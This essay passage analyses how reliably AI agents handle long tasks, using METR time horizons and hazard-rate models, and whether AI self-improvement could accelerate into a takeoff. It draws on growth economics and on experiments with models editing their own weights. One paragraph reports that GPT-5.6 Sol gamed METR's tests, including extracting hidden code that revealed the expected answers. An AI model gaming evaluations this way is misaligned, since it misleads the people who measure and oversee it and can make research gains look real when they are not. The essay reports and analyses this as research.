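If a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the project succeeds with probability *p*^100. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of such projects, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%. With 1,000 steps, the better agent finishes 37%, and the other succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. On a five-step task, a user would hardly notice the difference between the two agents.

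People make plenty of mistakes in long projects and still finish them, because they notice the mistakes and undo them. An agent can do the same. If it slips on 1% of steps but immediately notices 90% of its slips and redoes those steps, only about 0.1% of its steps stay wrong. It then finishes 90% of 100-step projects, with about one extra step per project. A slip noticed 20 steps later takes more work to fix, since the agent may have to redo everything after it. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset.

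### METR's time horizon

METR measures how agents cope with longer tasks by comparing them with people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a clear account of the method. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each result. METR times software engineers on each task, usually in about four attempts, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on the tasks and fits a curve,

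ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β differ from model to model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. GPT-4's is about four minutes, so GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four minutes. How long GPT-4 itself takes doesn't matter.

It isn't obvious why an agent that can do an eight-hour task should fail at a 16-hour one, which might be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents run a constant risk of failing in each minute of human time. If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, then

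*p* = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. Ord therefore took it as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

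The rule did fairly well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The rule did much worse on Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. From a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, it predicts 93 minutes. METR measured 27. (These are figures from METR's original suite. METR (2026) has since enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimates for many models have changed.)

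### Why the 80% horizon was so short

Noise may explain some of the gap. According to Aigazine, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from just under two hours to over 20 hours. But even if the 50% horizon were two hours, the predicted 80% horizon would be 39 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) tried a curve that lets the risk change as a task goes on:

*p* = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, and if *k* is less than 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant rate because every model's *k* was significantly below 1. With a *k* of 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon should be about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected this model's *k* to be closer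 to the human value, which would have explained the gap, and was puzzled that it wasn't.

A *k* below 1 could mean that an agent which has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it now understands the task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same kind of curve even if the risk within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this second possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If half the tasks in a suite have a half-life of one hour and the other half 20 hours, for example, the 50% horizon for the whole suite is about 194 minutes. Ord's rule then predicts an 80% horizon of just over an hour. The true figure is 41 minutes, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate early and the easy ones keep it up later. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can't show that the risk falls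 within a task, however precisely anyone measures them.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Four runs would always have the same outcome if an agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the others, but only one time in eight if it had an even chance on every task. Zhao reports that in METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task have the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So agents tend to fail repeatedly at particular tasks.

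Zhao also uses the repeated runs to estimate how the risk of failure changes during a task, under assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. The risk doesn't clearly fall for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, there is some evidence that it rises, as it would if errors compounded. In the newer data, this evidence disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with directly measured human times. The risk may also appear to rise because long tasks are harder than their human times suggest. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

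*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* develops the idea that long tasks are harder by treating a task's length somewhat like a chess player's rating, with the agent as the opponent. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of success is *T*₅₀/(*T*₅₀ + *t*), where *t* is the task's length and *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon. This makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. That gives 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matches METR's measurement, but 72 minutes for Opus 4.5, which doesn't. Whether long tasks are harder or just have more steps matters a great deal for automated research. If agents fail because of the number of steps, a company can divide the work and check each part, but that won't help if they fail because long tasks need better ideas.

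### The limits of METR's suite

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Ord's rule would give at least five hours at 80%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it is hard to be more precise. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can find a model's limit only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

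Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR caught Sol exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating as failure, Sol's 50% horizon is an estimated 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. If it discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Cheating is also a reliability problem, because an agent that behaved like this in a company's own research could report improvements that weren't there.

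The scale is uneven even well within its range. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks hardly get more difficult for models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of human time and used an expert's estimate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unlike real work, and METR itself lists most of the differences: programs score every result, no other agents take part, and very few tasks penalize a mistake. The suite will therefore overstate how long an agent can work alone where a single mistake has serious consequences.

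### Failures in real research

In September 2026, OpenAI reported on records of real tasks from its researchers' work. Among the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, over half had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

By October, according to a later report from OpenAI, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 23% and 13% in March. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) ("OpenAI revealed that its AI agents already complete almost half") relays OpenAI's warning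 that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise.

These figures differ from Ord's rule in the same direction as METR's. If the risk were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so a rate of 46% on tasks of about three hours would fall to 21% on tasks of about six hours, but the actual rate was 35%.

Ramez Naam argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement is still far too weak to sustain a takeoff. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he reads OpenAI's September chart as an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes, noting that OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about 12 times as long. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* repeated the exercise with OpenAI's newer data and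 got 16 minutes after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google gave about nine minutes.

Some of the gap comes from how the two sources count human time. METR times programmers with general skills, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. At that upper limit, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes could count as two and a half hours in METR's suite, which would account for most of the difference. Researchers may also step in because they have changed their minds, rather than because the agent has failed.

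The choice of success threshold also makes a large difference. The agents with an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes also completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which makes them very useful to someone who delegates one such task and checks the result. But a project that needs 20 tasks in a row to succeed, each with an 80% chance, will succeed about once in 87 attempts.

### Repeating earlier errors

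An agent's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models made more errors on long tasks when their own earlier errors were in the context window. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem, and it filled the window faster. Keeping only the most recent turns in the window greatly helped Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, but this approach works only if the task doesn't depend on anything earlier.

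*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) found a similar effect in 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. When the context window contained failed attempts at a problem, performance dropped by 10–20%, and new attempts tended to have the same structure as the old errors. The effect persisted when the models received feedback, and even when they had correctly recognized that the attempts were wrong. In the worst affected models, repeated revision could make the answers steadily worse.

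The earlier calculation about noticing a mistake and redoing the step assumed that the second try is as good as the first. These results suggest that it often isn't, unless the agent starts again with a clean context window. They also complicate the case for lasting memory, because an agent needs some record of its failures to learn from them, but the same record may make it more likely to repeat them. A short note about what went wrong might be safer than the full transcript, and a weight update might be safer still, since the failed attempt would no longer have to be in the context window.

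### What online learning could cure

Defenders of premise 4 can treat unreliability as one more gap for the model to close. How far it could do so depends on why it fails. An agent running training experiments on a company's computers might keep losing its results because the computers delete temporary files at midnight. It can learn to avoid this after one or two losses, and even a written note would be enough. The agent might also mistype a file name now and then, a different one each time. No single lesson would prevent these errors, although training might make the agent more careful in general, and an automatic check would catch most of them.

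Then the company installs a new type of chip that makes small errors in arithmetic. Nothing in the agent's experience has prepared it for this, so it will probably fail at least once. Research produces many such problems because it involves doing things nobody has done before.

The worst failures are those the agent doesn't detect. For example, if test questions leak into the training data, the results will look excellent, and an agent that learns from its apparent successes will learn to let test questions leak. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work OpenAI's agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If nobody spots these mistakes, online learning would reinforce the habits that led to them.

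Online learning might still leave many failures. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 40 of every 100 projects fail, 20 from causes that recur and 20 from random slips, new problems and unnoticed errors. If online learning removes 90% of the recurring failures, the success rate rises from 60% to 78%, but the chance that ten projects in a row succeed rises only from 0.6% to about 8%.

METR's repeated runs support premise 4, since agents that fail the same tasks each time have something definite to learn. OpenAI's figures also support it, since they vary widely between kinds of work, which suggests weak spots that practice could target. But an agent may fail a task every time because it lacks the necessary idea, and it can learn from the failure only if it finds out what the idea was. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the best agent captured only a quarter of the possible gain from experience,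 even though agents could see how they had done.

Reliability has also improved without online learning. According to Ord, *k* has hardly changed, while newer models have had a lower risk of failure at every task length. If horizons keep doubling every four months, raising success on tasks of a given length from 90% to 99% would take a little over a year under a constant risk (about tenfold growth in the horizon), or nearly two years with a *k* of 0.6 (about fiftyfold growth). Both estimates are shaky because nobody can yet measure 99% horizons well. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

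### How much reliability research needs

Research can tolerate more failure than surgery or air travel, because most failed experiments waste only time and money. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two of the most active human contributors told METR that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

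How much work an error wastes depends on how soon the company can find it. If the company can check only the finished result, an agent that gets 99% of steps right needs an average of 2.7 attempts, or about 270 steps, to complete a 100-step project. If the company can check every ten steps and have the agent repeat only the groups of ten that contain an error, the agent needs about 111 steps on average. Most experiments with small models allow such checks. The largest training runs allow far fewer, and an unnoticed error in one of them could waste months.

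A company also has to tell real improvements from luck. METR found on closer checking that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the speedrun were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. Suppose an agent tries 100 ideas, of which five work, using a test that detects 80% of good ideas but also passes 5% of useless ones. It will accept about four good ideas and five useless ones. If it repeats the test on those nine, about three good ideas will remain and usually no useless ones. Rerunning experiments can therefore make up for a lot of random error, but it can't correct a faulty test, because the same fault will affect every run.

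People can check the work as well, but this limits how many agents each person can use. If an agent needs ten minutes of help every four hours, one person can look after 24 agents. If the agents become eight times as fast but need as much help per task, each will need it every half hour, and one person can look after only three. This limit has not yet stopped the growth in agent use at OpenAI. Infobae reports that researchers there now run the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In a takeoff, however, people would become the bottleneck unless agents needed less and less help per task.

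Patel now thinks that AI research is similar enough to mathematics for agents to succeed at it through sheer persistence. He points to how quickly models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). Persistence works in mathematics partly because a proof checker can reject every failed attempt. In AI research, someone has to invent the checks, and models are still poor at this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which include more open-ended work. One test asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none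 of the resulting evaluations useful.

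## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Premise 5 is that research done by capable models will speed up further research enough to cause a takeoff. We can test this by assuming that developers have solved the problems of memory, learning and reliability, and that AI can do everything a human research team does. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next one.

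### Gains that produce further gains

Suppose an AI system finds a better way to train models, and the models trained that way find a further improvement *k* times as large. Those improvements lead to another, *k*² times as large as the first, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the whole chain is worth

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

times the first improvement. With a *k* of 0.5, that is twice as much, and with 0.9, ten times. In both cases AI improves AI and the gains build on each other, but each round is smaller than the last, so the process fades. If *k* is exactly 1, every round brings the same gain, and the total grows without limit but at a steady pace. Only above 1 does each round bring more than the one before.

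The early rounds look much the same on either side of the threshold. After three rounds, the total is 2.7 if *k* is 0.9 and 3.3 if *k* is 1.1, a difference that rough measurements could easily miss. After 30 rounds, the totals are 9.6 and about 164.

### Returns against rising difficulty

To see what determines *k*, we need a model of research. Economists often use one that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which progress comes from research effort but gets harder as knowledge advances. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, a developer can train an equally able model with half the compute. Let *R* be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

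growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or have the same ideas. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, *R* can grow with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient might let the company run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

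growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β).

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year and λ is 1.

| Return to research (λ/β) | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
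|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 14, 17, 20, 24 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12, 10, 9, 8, 7 | 6 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4, 3 | 3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With a return of 0.8, all ten still happen eventually because people or AI systems keep working, but each takes longer than the last. With a return of 1.25, progress accelerates, though the second doubling takes less than two months less time than the first.

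If the exponents never changed, a return above 1 would make efficiency infinite within a finite time (less than eight years if the return were 1.25). Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for any period in which AI speeds up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They expect the exponents to change, so an acceleration could start and later stop.

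The threshold is higher when AI does only part of the research. In general,

*k* = return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to software efficiency.

Each response is a ratio of percentage changes. If a 10% improvement in AI ability raises research effort by only 5%, the response is 0.5. If the return is 1.25 and ability rises in step with efficiency, *k* is then about 0.6, and self-improvement fades. With the same return, self-improvement would take off if effort also rose in step with ability.

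### Where the returns seem to lie

In industries from farming to semiconductors, research has become harder so quickly that steady progress has required ever more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Eth and Davidson (2025), also find that progress doesn't build on itself enough to accelerate on its own. But these studies measure how much existing ideas help people find new ones. AI that does research would add a kind of feedback that farming never had, in which the technology helps design its successor.

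Researchers can estimate the return to research by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect several published figures for both. Estimates of efficiency growth from pretraining alone include threefold a year, and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. Estimates for all training methods together are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. On the research effort side, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

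If total research effort grew threefold a year, efficiency growth of 2.5-fold would imply a return of ln 2.5 / ln 3 = 0.83. Growth of 3.5-fold would imply 1.14, and tenfold growth 2.1. The published figures are therefore compatible with anything from fading self-improvement to a fast takeoff. Better estimates would require the companies to disclose how much compute they have used to train models since 2024.

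The historical return may also overstate what AI could achieve on a fixed number of chips. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from methods that help only in large training runs. If the supply of compute stopped growing, such methods would contribute less.

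### The work that AI does not speed up

Full automation is a strong assumption, and relaxing it slightly can make a large difference. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest as it was, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If AI makes 80% of research ten times as fast, research as a whole gets 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the speed-up would be at most fivefold, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Automating more of the work raises the limit to 20-fold at 95% and a hundredfold at 99%, so the last few tasks matter far more than their share of research time suggests.

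A similar limit can apply to the software that AI is trying to improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute that process needs makes training 33% more efficient overall. Halving it again adds 20%, and a third halving adds 11%. Overall efficiency can never double. A single process may also have a natural ceiling. For instance, a program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at best become twice as fast.

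Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts". AI will probably help most where results are cheap to check, as in making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with new network designs, which are expensive to test. Progress would accelerate until the parts AI couldn't improve became the main limit, then slow down unless AI learned to improve those too. Observers could mistake the start of such a spurt for a takeoff.

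An acceleration could also last but stay narrow, because the loop only requires AI to get better at optimizing software. It would then satisfy premise 5 for AI research, while fields with little training data would change much more slowly, as Forethought expects.

### Researchers without enough chips

The main dispute about premise 5 concerns experiments. AI researchers can be copied, but each one needs chips to test its ideas. By one estimate, 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of released models. If those chips were already busy, extra AI researchers would mostly have to wait to use them.

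How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips, and the two were equally important to begin with. In a formula economists often use for combining two inputs, effective research effort would grow about 30-fold if thought is a good substitute for experiments (an elasticity of substitution of 2), tenfold if the elasticity is 1, and slightly less than twofold if it is 0.5.

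Those who expect a takeoff can point out that good researchers get more from each experiment, and that more efficient software lets the same chips run more small experiments. Those who doubt it reply that small experiments often don't show what will happen in a large model, and that large experiments still need a great many chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far companies substitute between researchers and chips as their relative prices change. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

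Companies can also use their earnings from AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues count this as part of the feedback, along with the data that AI gathers as more people use it. The pooling of lessons from many jobs that Patel describes would be one example of such data. In their full model, acceleration sustains itself if the contributions of better algorithms, of earnings and data, and of additional research compute add up to more than 1. If better algorithms contribute 0.6, the others together have to contribute more than 0.4. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so feedback through chip purchases is much slower than feedback through software alone.

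### Losses and delays

A promising result in a test does not always make the next AI researcher better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-improvement as a loop in which only part of each potential gain survives the development process, and that part takes time to improve later research. For example, each gain could in principle produce 1.3 times as much further gain, but only 70% of that might survive because some methods fail in large models or conflict with others. Each gain then produces only 0.91 times as much further gain (*k* = 0.91), and because this is below 1, the process fades.

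The delay determines how fast a strong loop runs. With a *k* of 1.2, the gain per round roughly doubles within a year if each round takes three months, but grows by only 20% if each round takes a year.

Lasting memory and online learning could shorten the delay. A model that learned from its own research could use a lesson the next day, without waiting for its successor to be trained. That could turn a slow acceleration into a very fast one. If *k* were 0.8, however, the loop would only reach its limit sooner. Memory and online learning could push *k* above 1 only if they made the model better at research, not just quicker to use its findings.

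In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to AI development and will automate engineering and basic research. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, for three reasons.

First, agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's average prediction error, whereas leading researchers make many changes work together without making the model worse in other ways. He estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty of training a pretrained model further. Automated searches for better network designs caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

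Lambert also thinks that adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and may still gain from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. In the growth model, these diminishing returns correspond to a low λ. Finally, he doubts that companies will let AI decide who gets chips worth billions of dollars.

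The argument about finding tasks for agents is weaker against premise 5 than against the view that present models will soon take off, because premise 5 concerns AI that could set its own tasks. Lambert replies that models will run into the same problem, but his only evidence is that the models' ideas are similar. A low λ does not by itself prevent a takeoff. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the return is 1.5 and progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last.

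### Experiments in which AI improves itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 27 billion weights edited itself, whereas in the MIT experiment a leading model edited a much smaller one. In each session, the Qwen model looked at its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, examined its weights and internal signals, and wrote short programs to change the weights. It could run 20 tests, mostly to compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. The software blocked ordinary training. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it on a reserved set of problems, and the model could then withdraw it.

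The original model answered 57.2% of new problems correctly. In five of eight sessions, the model either withdrew its edit or never kept one. The edits it submitted in the other three raised the score to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. Only the last two gains, of 4.0 and 6.6 points, were statistically significant. They are well supported because Fan and colleagues used 490 problems with eight answers each and fixed the test in advance.

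According to an appendix, all eight sessions started from the original weights and differed only in the random seed, so later sessions did not build on earlier ones. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, and the best happened to come last. The abstract describes this as a model that "keeps getting better" and whose accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but three edits of different quality would arrive in ascending order by chance one time in six. If the best had come first, accuracy would have risen and then fallen. Counting sessions without an edit as zero, the average gain was about 1.4 points per session.

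The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, slightly more than accuracy rose. So the edit probably let the model use a skill it already had, much as Astra's edit had done for the smaller model. Such edits are useful, but they can add only limited further gains because each fault can be removed only once.

Fan and colleagues did not have an edited model run the next session on itself, and leave that to future work. That experiment would test whether the improvement is recursive. If it is, the edited model should find better edits than the original does with the same number of tests, and its successors should do better still. Eight more sessions from the original weights would not show this, even if one reached 70%.

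Fan and colleagues' comparison of model sizes gives some reason for optimism. Under the same rules, a model with two billion weights made no edits, while models with four and nine billion damaged themselves. Better models may therefore be better at editing themselves, which a strong loop requires. But the paper reports only one complete self-editing session for each of these smaller models.

They also overwrote part of one weight matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, which reduced its score from 58.5% to zero. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, and it raised the score to 33%. However, the repair didn't require a damaged model to reason, and the fault stood out because the largest damaged weight was 1,397 times as large as a typical one in the same matrix. The model correctly identified the damaged matrix but also altered 19 others. If it had made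 only its changes to the damaged matrix, the score would have risen to 55%.

Other systems rewrite the software around a model instead of its weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, evolves an agent's code, including the code the agent uses to modify itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. HyperAgents, a later system from some of the same researchers, can also improve the part of itself that makes improvements.

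*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested HyperAgents and two other methods on six games. After each game, the agent could revise its notes, instructions or code, but the language model stayed the same. Scores on new games of the same kind and difficulty rose in 16 of the 18 pairings of method and game. They rose in 14 on harder versions, and in only nine on a different game that relied on the same main ability. In eight pairings, agents that replayed a game they had met during the process did worse than they had the first time.

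Changes to the improver itself are more relevant to premise 5. HyperAgents could rewrite its improver, but none of the 915 changes that the three methods kept in the main experiment did so. Xu and colleagues then explicitly invited such changes in a small experiment on one combat game. The agent scored 0.751 at the start, 1.207 after improvement with a fixed improver, and 1.326 with an editable one, so the gain was about a quarter larger with the editable improver. This is direct but slight evidence that AI can get better at improving AI. A takeoff would require the effect to continue over many rounds.

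In *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the gains come from written knowledge. The system, developed at Alibaba, divides practice tasks among copies of a model, which diagnose failures, revise skill files and record what they have learned about learning. On held-out legal tasks, the share that met every requirement rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. Notes improved results more than in the earlier experiments with skill files, and without help from a stronger model. But the model and the software that ran it stayed fixed, and the loop stops when no edit helps or the budget runs out. The result shows that AI can adapt to a new field, which is more relevant to premise 4 than to whether successive gains grow.

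### Signs from the companies

AI companies can use AI to help build new models as well as adjust existing ones. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to the company's own index. However, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Amdahl's law explains why there is no contradiction. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it.

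Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop directly. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. The feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration for now, although they find it has been getting stronger.

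The ratio of 9 to 15 gives a *k* of about 0.6. If *k* stayed there, feedback would eventually make progress about 2.5 times as fast as growth in staff and chips alone would. At 12% per point, *k* would be 0.8 and progress would be five times as fast. So AI could greatly speed up research while the loop remained below the threshold. As *k* approaches 1, small errors in estimating it change the forecast a lot.

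The estimate could easily be wrong by enough to matter. The index gains 15 points in about a year. Over that span, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold increase in research productivity, and 15% per point compounds to an eightfold increase. It would be surprising if research as a whole had become several times as productive just because engineers finish their programs sooner, so 9% may be too high. But reports about engineers don't include any ideas that AI contributes, so an estimate of the loop based on them would be too low if those ideas became important.

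METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before fits a feedback loop below the threshold. If AI caused the entire speedup and the feedback had had its full effect, *k* would be about 0.47. But feedback takes time, so the same figure could come from the early rounds of a stronger loop. Naam argues against a takeoff based on how long agents can work without help. That is a good measure of how much supervision they need, but *k* depends on how much faster research gets as they improve.

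Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though they say politics and regulation could slow it even if the technical conditions were met. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI, so that the loop can be estimated better. They found no public data on the compute that companies use to run their AI researchers.
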